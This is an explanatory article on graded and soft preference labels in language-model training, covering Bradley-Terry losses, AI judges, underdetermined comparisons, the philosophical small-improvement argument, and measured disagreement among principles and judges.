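# Graded and soft preference labels for comparisons that have no settled answer

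## How comparisons become labels, and what a hard label leaves out

AI developers use preference labels to teach a language model which answers to favour. A person, or another model, reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one, and training then makes responses of the chosen kind more likely. Most labels are hard labels, which record only which response won. Others record a probability, a grade such as "slightly better", or a verdict that neither response wins. This extra information matters most for comparisons that have no settled answer, where another careful reader could have picked the other response.

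### Comparing two responses

Developers turned to comparisons because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Contractors watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds on average. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers stored ties as half-and-half labels and left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

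With language models, raters compare texts instead of clips. A developer samples two responses to the same prompt, a human rater picks one, and the developer uses these choices to train the model further. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A user asks a chatbot whether to visit a friend who has stopped answering messages. Response A encourages the visit, and Response B urges respect for the friend's privacy. The rater's only written principle is to "choose the response that shows more care for the people involved". Both responses show care. A is better if the friend is ill or in trouble, and B is better if she wants some distance, but the prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell which is true. The principle also doesn't rank presence above restraint. The comparison is therefore underdetermined, meaning that the stated criterion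 and the available information do not settle which response is better.

### From human raters to an AI judge

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now get many of their labels from a language model acting as judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) established this approach at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question containing a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing the less harmful reply. They drew the principle at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while human raters continued to label helpfulness.

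In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace human labels. They trained one model on each kind of label and asked people to compare both models with a baseline that had no preference training. On summarisation, people preferred the human-label model to the baseline 73% of the time and the AI-label model 71% of the time. When people compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred each about equally often. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. These preference rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how the AI judge handles a pair like the one about the silent friend. When Lee and colleagues checked the judge's summarisation labels against human choices, they kept only pairs on which the human raters had been highly confident.

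The practice is now used outside experiments. In a January 2026 post announcing a new constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce "rankings of possible responses" for training later versions. The company also replaced its list of standalone principles with long explanations of the values behind them, partly because it wants its models to use judgment where no specific rule fits.

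Applying a short principle also takes judgment. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) breaks a single preference decision into steps: the judge interprets the request, maps it onto principles that may be vague or in conflict, decides which consideration takes priority, and then picks a response. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a very general instruction, such as telling a model to be "just", leaves the interpretation to the model, and proposes adding a body of decided cases to show what the principles mean. For the silent friend, the judge has to decide what "care" means before it can apply the principle, and the label doesn't record how it decided.

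The outcome depends partly on the judge. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the same principles, which other runs had extracted from existing preference datasets, and asked which response each principle favoured. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they picked the same response about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues stress the difference between the two figures, which they attribute to models reading the same words differently. But the 81% is also low, since it means a single model disagreed with itself about 19% of the time, compared with about 27% for two different models.

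### What a reward model learns from the labels

Developers rarely have a label for every response a model might give, so they train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and one response and returns a score. The link between scores and choices is an assumption that dates from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

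P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function. Only the gap d = a − b counts; adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.41 gives 0.6, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

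Training adjusts the scores until these predicted probabilities fit the labels, and the usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For a hard label that names A the winner, the loss is

loss = −log σ(d).

The loss on a hard label shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows but never reaches zero, so training on that label alone would always push the scores further apart. The rest of the data and any restraints the developer builds into training keep the gap from growing without limit.

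A soft label replaces the named winner with a number p between 0 and 1, attached to the statement "A is better". A judge's output probabilities can supply such a number, as can a count of votes. The loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

When p = 1, the right-hand term is zero and the loss reduces to the hard-label loss. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss has a minimum at the gap where σ(d) = p. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 2 points, a predicted probability of 0.88. Training on a hard label for A widens the gap, while training on a soft label of 0.6 narrows it, because the predicted probability is already above 0.6. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this probability form for its theoretical analysis, but labels of 1 or 0 remain standard, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*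 (2026) still presents them as the ordinary framework.

In RLHF the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that needs no separate reward model. For any reward, the best language model under that penalty has an explicit formula. Rearranging it gives a response's reward in terms of how much more probable the trained model makes the response than the reference copy does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. The developer can therefore substitute this difference for d in the loss above and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

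### The same label for an open pair and an obvious one

A third response to the example, C, mocks the friend and tells the user to break into her flat. Under the principle about care, A is obviously better than C. If a judge picks A over both B and C, the dataset gains two records of the same form, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser. Hypothetical vote counts show what these records leave out.

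| | A against B (open) | A against C (obvious) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters out of 100 who prefer A | 60 | 99 |
| Hard label, by majority | A wins | A wins |
| Score gap with the lowest loss, hard label | none: wider is always better | none: wider is always better |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Score gap with the lowest loss, soft label | 0.41 | 4.6 |

If the developer kept all 100 votes on A against B as separate hard labels, their average loss would equal the soft-label loss with p = 0.6, so the labels would preserve the split. The split disappears when the developer collects only one vote, or collects many and stores only the majority. A reward model might in principle recover some of this information from similar pairs, where responses like A win some comparisons and lose others.

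In practice, recovery seems to be poor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets with several human annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that reward models assign similar gaps to agreed and contested pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority. One model, trained on combined 1-to-5 ratings from HelpSteer2, did distinguish them somewhat. Its average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to that for agreed pairs than to that for ties.

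### Two readings of a label of 0.6

Suppose the developer keeps the probability, and the judge gives 0.6 for A over B. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that the first response is preferred, and treats mistaken labels separately, as random flips. A single number from a judge doesn't separate preference from labeling error, so the 0.6 could mean two quite different things.

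On the open-comparison reading, a label of 0.6 means that thoughtful people applying the principle to these two responses would split roughly sixty to forty, and a more capable judge with the same information would still give a label near 0.6. On the judge-error reading, the comparison has an answer, but the judge is unsure of it or reports it with the wrong degree of confidence, so a better judge would move the label towards 0 or 1.

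The loss function takes in only p, so training aims for the same gap of 0.41 whether the comparison is nearly open or has an answer. A gap that small is about right for a nearly open comparison, but when there is an answer, it teaches the reward model the right preference too weakly or teaches it the wrong one.

Christiano and colleagues accounted separately for ties between clips and random answers by the rater. They gave equally good clips a half-and-half label, and they assumed that a human rater answers at random 10% of the time, however clear the comparison. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that the rater prefers one clip can never exceed 0.95.

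With an AI judge, uncertainty is easy to confuse with inconsistency. Judges often show position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response appears in a particular place, and Lee and colleagues counter it by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.6 in both orders produces a label of 0.6. So does a judge that gives A 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second, although this judge fairly firmly favoured a different response each time.

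There is evidence that both situations are common. In the preprint *Whose Gold?*, independent researcher Jha (2026) examined the MultiPref pairs on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two screened experts also agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these pairs, the crowdworkers and the experts preferred opposite responses. With only two people on each side, some of those disagreements could be chance, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that every pair has an answer plain to any attentive reader. In the same study, three AI judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the responses. Order has no bearing on which response is better, so these reversals are a defect of the judge, though a judge may well be more likely to reverse when the two responses are close in quality.

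Calibration alone cannot show whether a label of 0.6 reflects a judge's uncertainty about a definite answer or a split among raters. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies they are meant to predict, so that the first response turns out better in about 60% of the pairs it labels 0.6. Bai and colleagues expected their soft labels to be "fairly well-calibrated", and found them reasonably so on a set of test comparisons. But the researchers had written those comparisons themselves and decided in advance which response should win. A judge can pass such a test when every pair has a definite answer and it cannot tell in which pairs the first response is better. It would give the same labels, and match single human votes equally well, if raters split sixty to forty on every pair.

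## The different ways a comparison can be undecided

At least six different conditions can produce a label of 0.5, and equality between the two responses is only one of them. A developer would want to respond to these conditions differently. Some can be resolved with another fact about the user, others with a clearer principle or a better judge, and some don't need fixing.

### Six conditions behind one label

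The example of the silent friend can illustrate all six, with small changes.

The responses may be equally good. Suppose both encourage the visit in the same tone, give the same advice, and differ only in which suggestion comes first. A judge that must name a winner has to pick arbitrarily.

Two responses may be good in ways that do not trade off. Suppose everyone knows all the relevant facts. The friend is feeling low but is safe, and she would be touched by a visit but also a little embarrassed. Response A offers her company, Response B spares her the embarrassment, and there may be no rate at which one makes up for the other. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers apply the word to things we can rank but cannot measure on a common scale, while others, including the legal philosopher Joseph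 Raz, apply it only to things we cannot even rank. Only Raz's sense leads to a label near 0.5. The entry also describes what James Griffin called "trumping", in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Those values do not trade off either, but a comparison between them has a clear answer.

Principles may conflict. Suppose the developer explains that "care" means offering help in person, and adds a second principle, to protect people's privacy. The first principle now clearly favours A and the second clearly favours B, but the developer has not ranked them.

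A comparison can be undecided because the principle is vague or because it is irrelevant to both responses. The original wording alone is vague, since "care" could mean presence or restraint. A principle against racist language would be irrelevant, since neither response contains any.

A fact about the user or the friend may be missing. In the original prompt, we don't know whether the friend is ill or wants some distance.

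Finally, the judge may miss relevant information or be inconsistent. Suppose the user mentioned several messages earlier that the friend had asked everyone to leave her alone until after her exams. That makes B better, but a judge that overlooks the message may still give 0.5. Strong position bias can also produce 0.5 when the developer averages the judge's scores over both orders.

Real comparisons often combine these conditions. The original prompt about the friend has a missing fact and a vague principle, and it might well stay undecided even if someone supplied the fact and clarified the principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes a similar distinction from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that people who write rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Whether the friend is ill is a question of fact, but learning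 the answer would not settle whether care should mean presence or restraint, which is a question of aim.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in labels that would remain no matter how much anyone knew about the item, like the spread in rolls of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more information would reduce, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded. The six conditions only partly fit this division.

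| Condition | What could move the label away from 0.5 | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | A small change to either response | Aleatoric |
| Good in ways that do not trade off | A large change to either response | Aleatoric, unless a ranking exists that nobody can discover |
| Principles conflict | A ranking of the principles | Aleatoric under the principles as written |
| Principle vague or silent | A clearer or additional principle | Aleatoric under the principle as written |
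| Fact missing | The fact | Epistemic, but aleatoric for a judge that cannot ask |
| Judge ignorant or inconsistent | A better judge | Ignorance is epistemic; inconsistency is hard to place |

The missing fact is hard to classify because its classification depends on what counts as the item. If the item is the friend's actual situation, the uncertainty is epistemic, since one phone call could remove it. If the item is the prompt, even the best possible judge would still be unsure, because the judge sees nothing else, and different raters would keep guessing differently. A developer whose model can ask the user a question should probably treat the uncertainty as epistemic, but that classification is of little use to a developer with a fixed dataset of old conversations.

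When principles are vague or conflict, a developer who rewrites them replaces an open question with a new one. The uncertainty looks epistemic because better principles can reduce it, but a developer who decides that "care" means presence has learned nothing new about the two responses, and the original question was as open as it seemed.

The most awkward case is inconsistency, where a judge's verdict on the same input changes at random from one run to the next. No further fact about the friend would stop this, so the spread strictly meets the definition of aleatoric. "Aleatoric" therefore does not mean the same as "open". Aleatoric spread can also occur when every rater is sure. For example, sixty raters could firmly choose A and forty firmly choose B because they weigh company and privacy differently.

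### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is the standard case that two responses can be unequal even when neither is better than the other. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Raz and others later took it up. The philosopher Ruth Chang sets it out in three premises and a conclusion in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She always compares things in a particular respect, which for the silent friend is care for the people involved. Let A+ be Response A with one small improvement, such as a suggestion to bring the friend some soup.

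1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equal to B.

The conclusion follows from how equality works. If two people are exactly the same height, anyone taller than one is taller than the other. Similarly, if A and B were exactly equal, A+ would have to be better than B because it is better than A. That contradicts premise 3. Chang's example compares a career in law with one in philosophy. If neither is better, an extra $1,000 in the lawyer's salary makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but it doesn't seem to make it better than the career in philosophy.

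Philosophers disagree about how two things are related when neither is better and they are not equal. Raz and others conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par". She argues for this by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is plainly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small step in a single respect can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The dispute matters for the theory of rational choice, because many philosophers think a choice is justified only if the options are comparable, but it matters less for preference labels, since on both views the comparison has no winner and is not a tie.

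A much more important objection for labels is that we may simply not know how the responses compare. Perhaps A is better than B, or they are equal, and people who accept premises 1 and 3 are mistaking their own uncertainty for a fact about the responses. Chang has several replies. In her first example, someone tries a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information and is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. In the second example, an appointments committee studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang says that the committee members have positive evidence for this, not just a lack of evidence for a winner, and that anyone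 who thinks such judgments are always mistaken should explain the mistake.

These replies carry over to AI judges only in part. A human rater who says which answer she likes better has something like the tea drinker's authority, but an AI judge deciding which answer shows more care for a third person does not. The committee's verdict counts as evidence because we already trust the committee to compare philosophers carefully, whereas the AI judge's reliability is in doubt.

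Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Take two very different careers, X and Y, and vary the salary of X a little at a time. X is better than Y if its salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then there must be some salary in between at which X is neither better nor worse than Y. X and Y can't be equal at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make X better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one, contradicting the assumption.

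This closely resembles the ancient puzzle about baldness, in which one hair never makes the difference and so everyone ends up bald. The resemblance motivates the other main objection, that "better than" is vague and hard comparisons are its borderline cases. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome goes further, according to the bibliography site PhilPapers, and holds that incommensurability is vagueness. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, as when we decide to call an orange-red patch "red", but that deciding to call the legal career "better" doesn't help the person who has to choose.

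A developer doesn't need to resolve the dispute about vagueness, because on most accounts even a better judge would have no answer to find. The exception is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On that view, A and B do have a ranking, but no information could reveal it. This kind of ignorance doesn't fit the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

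### Running the argument as a test

The argument translates into a test that a developer can run on a judge.

1. Find a pair, A and B, that the judge labels near 0.5 in both orders.
2. Edit A to make a slightly better version, A+, ideally without making it longer. Check that the judge prefers A+ to A in both orders.
3. Ask the judge to compare A+ with B.
4. Repeat with an improved version of B against A.

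The Bradley-Terry model predicts the result of step 3 from the first two labels. Suppose the judge gives A over B a probability of 0.5 and A+ over A a probability of 0.9. The score gaps are then 0 and 2.2, which add up to a gap of 2.2 between A+ and B, so A+ should also beat B with a probability of 0.9. A judge who treats A and B as equal should give a result close to 0.9. If the result stays near 0.5 instead, equality doesn't explain the first label, and the model can't reproduce all three labels by giving each option a single score.

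A reward model trained on those three labels could not match all of them. If the labels have equal weight and the scores are unconstrained, the best fit gives A+ a probability of 0.76 over A and 0.64 over B, and gives A a probability of 0.36 over B. The model would understate the one clear preference and learn two that the judge never expressed, for A+ over B and for B over A.

A result near 0.5 rules out equality, but it doesn't show that the two responses are good in ways that do not trade off. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the friend is ill and that she wants to be alone. If she is ill, the soup makes A+ better than A, but A was already beating B. If she wants to be alone, B still wins. The label for A+ against B therefore stays at 0.5 only because the judge doesn't know which is true. A vague principle has the same effect: on one reading of "care" A was already ahead,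 and on the other the soup doesn't help. This is a practical form of Espinoza's objection.

The developer can also look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the label shifts when the prompt mentions that the friend is ill, the missing fact was at least part of the reason the comparison was undecided. If it shifts when the principle defines "care", the wording was at least part of the reason. If it shifts when the principles are ranked, a conflict between them contributed.

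Poor judgment is harder to exclude. Step 2 catches a judge that chooses only by position, because it won't reliably prefer A+ to A. But A+ differs from A only by one added kindness, and spotting that is much easier than weighing two unlike answers. A judge could therefore pass step 2 and still weigh unlike answers badly, which would produce the same pattern as a real lack of trade-off.

Chang's sliding salary suggests a partial remedy. The developer can improve response A in small steps and record how large the improvement must be before the label moves from 0.5. The label should move at once if the responses are equal, but stay at 0.5 through some small improvements in the other cases. If stronger judges need a smaller improvement on the same pairs, some of the delay came from the weaker judges' ignorance. If the improvement needed is about the same from one judge to the next, that is some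 evidence that the comparison is open, though judges with similar training could all be missing the same thing.

### How often principles agree, conflict or are silent

The test works on one pair at a time. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) asked how far a whole list of principles settles the comparisons in a dataset. They borrow the idea of discretion from legal theory, where judges have to use it when the law doesn't settle a case. They define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators have in deciding which outputs are "better" or "safer".

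They assign each principle a value of 1 if it favours one response, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it favours neither. Every pair then falls into one of three classes:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other one.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

An annotator has no discretion when there is consensus among the principles. When they conflict, she has to decide which matters more, and when they are all indifferent, she has no guidance from them. Consensus is defined broadly, so one principle that slightly favours A is enough even if twenty others are indifferent.

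Buyl and colleagues applied this to human choices about safety in PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the American public proposed rules for a chatbot. GPT-4o decided which response, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

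If GPT-4o applied the principles correctly, they settle fewer than four-fifths of comparisons, because the indifferent pairs are completely unsettled too. The share of conflicts is then a minimum for the share of pairs that need discretion. But that is a large assumption. If five principles all really favour A, and a judge misapplies each one 5% of the time, independently, it will report a conflict on 23% of such pairs. A fairly good judge could therefore produce the whole measured rate of conflict through errors alone. GPT-4o's mistakes probably aren't independent, which would lower the figure. A judge that applies every principle to match its general impression of which response is better would make the opposite error and report too much consensus.

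When there was a consensus, the human annotators chose against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which seems too strong, because the annotators weren't applying these 21 principles and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about harm. The disagreement could come from careless annotators, GPT-4o's errors or considerations that the principles leave out. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when asked for its overall preference, but that only shows that its preferences are consistent with its own readings of the principles. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%.

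The results on conflicts reveal more about the judges. For each annotator, human or AI, the researchers estimated a priority for every principle from how often it prevailed in a conflict, much as a chess rating summarises wins and losses. They then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that two annotators ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings would give 0%, and unrelated ones about 50%. Compared with the human annotators on HH-RLHF, the figure was 35% for GPT-4o and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. A judge that picked at random would also get about 50%, so DeepSeek-V3's figure on its own could reflect either different priorities or noise. But GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broadly similar priorities to one another, with support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly near the top. Random errors wouldn't produce that similarity, so these models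 seem to resolve conflicts in a fairly consistent way that the principles don't specify.

Buyl and colleagues point out that a longer list of principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but is also likely to create more conflicts. More specific principles conflict less often but apply to fewer pairs.

### Disagreement about a single rule

Counting conflicts assumes that each principle has a clear meaning. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens when readers interpret the same rule differently. They asked judges whether a single response complied with a rule, so their results apply only indirectly to comparisons.

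Their measure begins with a set of "reasonable interpreters". Each one reads the rule by a strategy that relies on the text, has some legal or practical basis and is internally consistent. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, disagreement is the entropy of those shares:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

With twelve interpreters and two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all twelve agree, 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split six to six. He and colleagues say this entropy approximates the aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity, of the rules in a particular case.

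In one experiment, five open-weight models served as the interpreters and judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of conversations.

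Judges' errors could explain much of this disagreement. If five judges each make independent errors on 15% of perfectly clear questions, they will disagree on 56% of the questions. For them to disagree on 85%, each judge would have to answer about a third of the questions wrongly. But the same five models judged every rule, and some rules produced far more disagreement than others, so the wording or subject of the rule must matter too.

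The researchers found better evidence that interpretation matters when they told all five models how to read the rules. They wrote twelve strategies based on legal practice, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them in light of their purpose, and tested them on the five rules with the most disagreement. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy. If the models had only been making random mistakes, a shared way of reading shouldn't have brought them closer together. The effect varied, though, and for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few strategies helped.

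He and colleagues also tried rewriting the five rules that had divided the twelve interpreters most. In this experiment the interpreters were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted with each of the twelve strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version the researchers repeatedly kept the wording that caused the least disagreement, and in another they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations not used for the rewriting. Average entropy, which had ranged from 0.265 to 0.413, fell to between 0.016 and 0.096. Seven human annotators checked the new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in those the researchers selected.

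The reductions are large, but some of the new rules look easier to satisfy. One original rule required a response to "respect" everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family and property rights. The rewritten rule only forbids infringing them. Readers can disagree about whether a cake recipe respects anyone's privacy, but nobody will think the recipe infringes it. A rule that almost every response satisfies has an entropy close to zero, but it is of little use for choosing between two responses that both comply. This kind of rewriting may therefore replace a vague rule with one that doesn't favor either response.

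Another weakness is that all twelve interpreters are the same model, Qwen. If Qwen didn't follow the instructions about how to read, all twelve would return the same verdict and even a very vague rule would appear clear. If the instructions made its verdicts erratic, a clear rule would appear vague. The fall in entropy shows that the new wordings led Qwen to more uniform verdicts. Other models might still interpret them differently, and He and colleagues warn that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author meant.

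### Combining the votes of many principles

A judge that knows what each principle favours still has to combine those verdicts into one choice. Suppose care and practical usefulness favour visiting the silent friend, and privacy favours leaving her alone. The judge would choose the visit if it simply counted principles, but would choose to leave her alone if it put privacy first.

Clifford and colleagues, who compared different models reading the same principles, also measured how much the method of combining the principles matters. A language model recorded a vote for each principle on each pair of responses: A, B or not applicable. A majority vote counted all applicable principles equally, while a priority vote followed the applicable principle with the best record of matching human choices. The researchers also trained decision trees on the votes. Finally, they gave a language model the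 full list of principles and the two responses, and let it choose between them without the recorded votes.

They ran this with six models on three preference datasets, using up to 30 principles at a time. They then rewrote weak principles, using examples where those principles had failed, and ran it again. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which two methods chose the same response. Two methods that guessed independently would agree on 50%.

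| Methods compared | Original principles | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority vote | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Language model and priority vote | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Language model and decision tree | 67.3 | 74.8 |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4 | 85.7 |

So on roughly a quarter of pairs, the outcome depended on whether a language model weighed the principles or a majority vote combined them. With the original principles, the language model matched human choices 64.5% of the time, against 60.7% for the majority vote. After the rewriting, the two were almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%. Clifford and colleagues take this to mean that the language model had been filling gaps in the original principles with its own preferences.

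Some of the disagreement arose because the original principles were often very narrow, such as a preference for responses with more specific hashtags. Each principle applied to about 14% of the training pairs on average, so only about four of the thirty applied to a typical pair. Ties must have been fairly common, and the majority vote resolved every tie in favour of response A. The rewritten principles applied more widely, so part of the improvement may come from fewer ties.

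An inconsistent judge would also lower the agreement between the language model and the majority vote, because the two rely on separate calls to the model. A single model changed 19% of its votes on a second run, which suggests that a sizeable part of the gap could be noise, although voting on one principle isn't the same task as choosing with the full list in view. Comparing the majority vote with the priority vote avoids this problem, since both use the same recorded votes. These two methods still chose different responses on about 17% of pairs with the original principles and 14% after the rewriting. Those differences come from the rule for combining votes, including the rule for ties, although voting errors could inflate them by creating conflicts that a better judge would not have found.

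## Labels that are probabilities: where the number comes from and what it is a probability of

When a dataset gives 0.6 for "A is better", the number may come from the probabilities a judge assigns to its two possible answers, how often the judge picks A over repeated runs, the votes of several raters, judges or principles, or the judge's stated confidence. These are probabilities of different events, so they can differ for the same pair even when nobody has made a mistake.

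### Probabilities of the answer tokens

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A developer who tells the judge to answer "1" or "2" can read these probabilities directly. Lee and colleagues took the logarithms of the two probabilities, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and rescaled them so that the two options add up to 1:

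p = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂)).

Suppose the judge reads the two replies about the silent friend and gives a probability of 0.48 to "1" (Response A), 0.12 to "2" (Response B) and the remaining 0.40 to other openings, such as "Both". The label is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. Rescaling removes the 0.40, which may have been the clearest sign that the judge was not inclined to name a winner.

The number is the probability that this judge, given this exact prompt, writes "1" next, provided it writes one of the two options. It depends on the judge's writing habits as well as the quality of the responses. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 99 and found that it gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and only 0.002 to each neighbouring number. This gap probably reflects a habit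 of writing multiples of 5, since it is implausible that responses worth 85 are eighteen times as common as responses worth 84.

### Repeated runs of one judge

The developer can instead run the judge n times and record the share of runs that pick A. This share estimates the probability that another run of the same judge, with the same settings, picks A. If the judge answers without reasoning first, and the developer samples from its probabilities unchanged, the share is only an estimate of the token probability, and a rough one when n is small. With ten runs and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15.

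The sampling settings can change the probability a great deal, even when the two responses and the principle stay the same. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the model divides its log-probabilities by it before sampling. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, which turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.69. At a temperature of 0.2, the same 0.6 becomes 0.88, and at 0 the judge should always pick the more probable option.

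Repetition adds something new when the judge reasons before it answers. If r stands for a piece of reasoning that the judge might write, then

P(A) = Σ P(r) P(A | r).

A developer who reads the token probabilities after one piece of reasoning, r, gets only P(A | r), the probability of A given that reasoning, which is often close to 0 or 1. Suppose the judge's reasoning leads to A in 60% of runs and to B in 40%. Each reading is then close to 1 or 0, and the developer has to average over repeated runs to estimate the 0.6.

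### Votes from several raters, judges or principles

With M voters, the label is the fraction who prefer A, read as the probability that a voter drawn at random from the same pool prefers A. That probability is specific to the pool. Crowdworkers and trained counsellors might well split differently over the silent friend, and each group's share would be correct for its own pool. The fraction also includes votes cast by mistake.

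*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives this kind of vote count as one way to estimate a soft label, and cites variation in preferences across individuals as its motivation. In its experiments, though, the numbers come from a single model, Google's PaLM 2-L, so one judge's probabilities stand in for a split among people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats preference training as a statistical problem, explicitly describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers the first response with an AI proxy, and raises the question of how well the proxy matches human judgment.

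A label can also come from a list of principles, with each principle counting as one vote. The label is then the probability that a principle drawn at random from the list favours A, so a developer who words the same concern in three ways gives it three votes.

Bai and colleagues drew one of their sixteen principles at random for each comparison, so each label reflects a single principle rather than a vote among all sixteen. Suppose ten of the principles would lead the judge to give A a probability of 0.95, and the other six a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.61, but the label in the dataset is either 0.95 or 0.05, because the researchers generated only one comparison per prompt. The reward model has to learn the average from similar pairs that were labeled under other principles. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from all sixteen made the reward model notably more robust than using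 one principle for every label. Buyl and colleagues object that random draws leave open which principle should take priority in a conflict.

### Confidence that the judge states

A developer can also ask the judge how sure it is. The judge may answer with a number, such as "75%", or a phrase, such as "fairly confident", which the developer has to convert into a number by some rule. Human raters also report how sure they are. In the summarisation data that Lee and colleagues used, raters marked each comparison on a scale of up to 9, and scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9 counted as high confidence.

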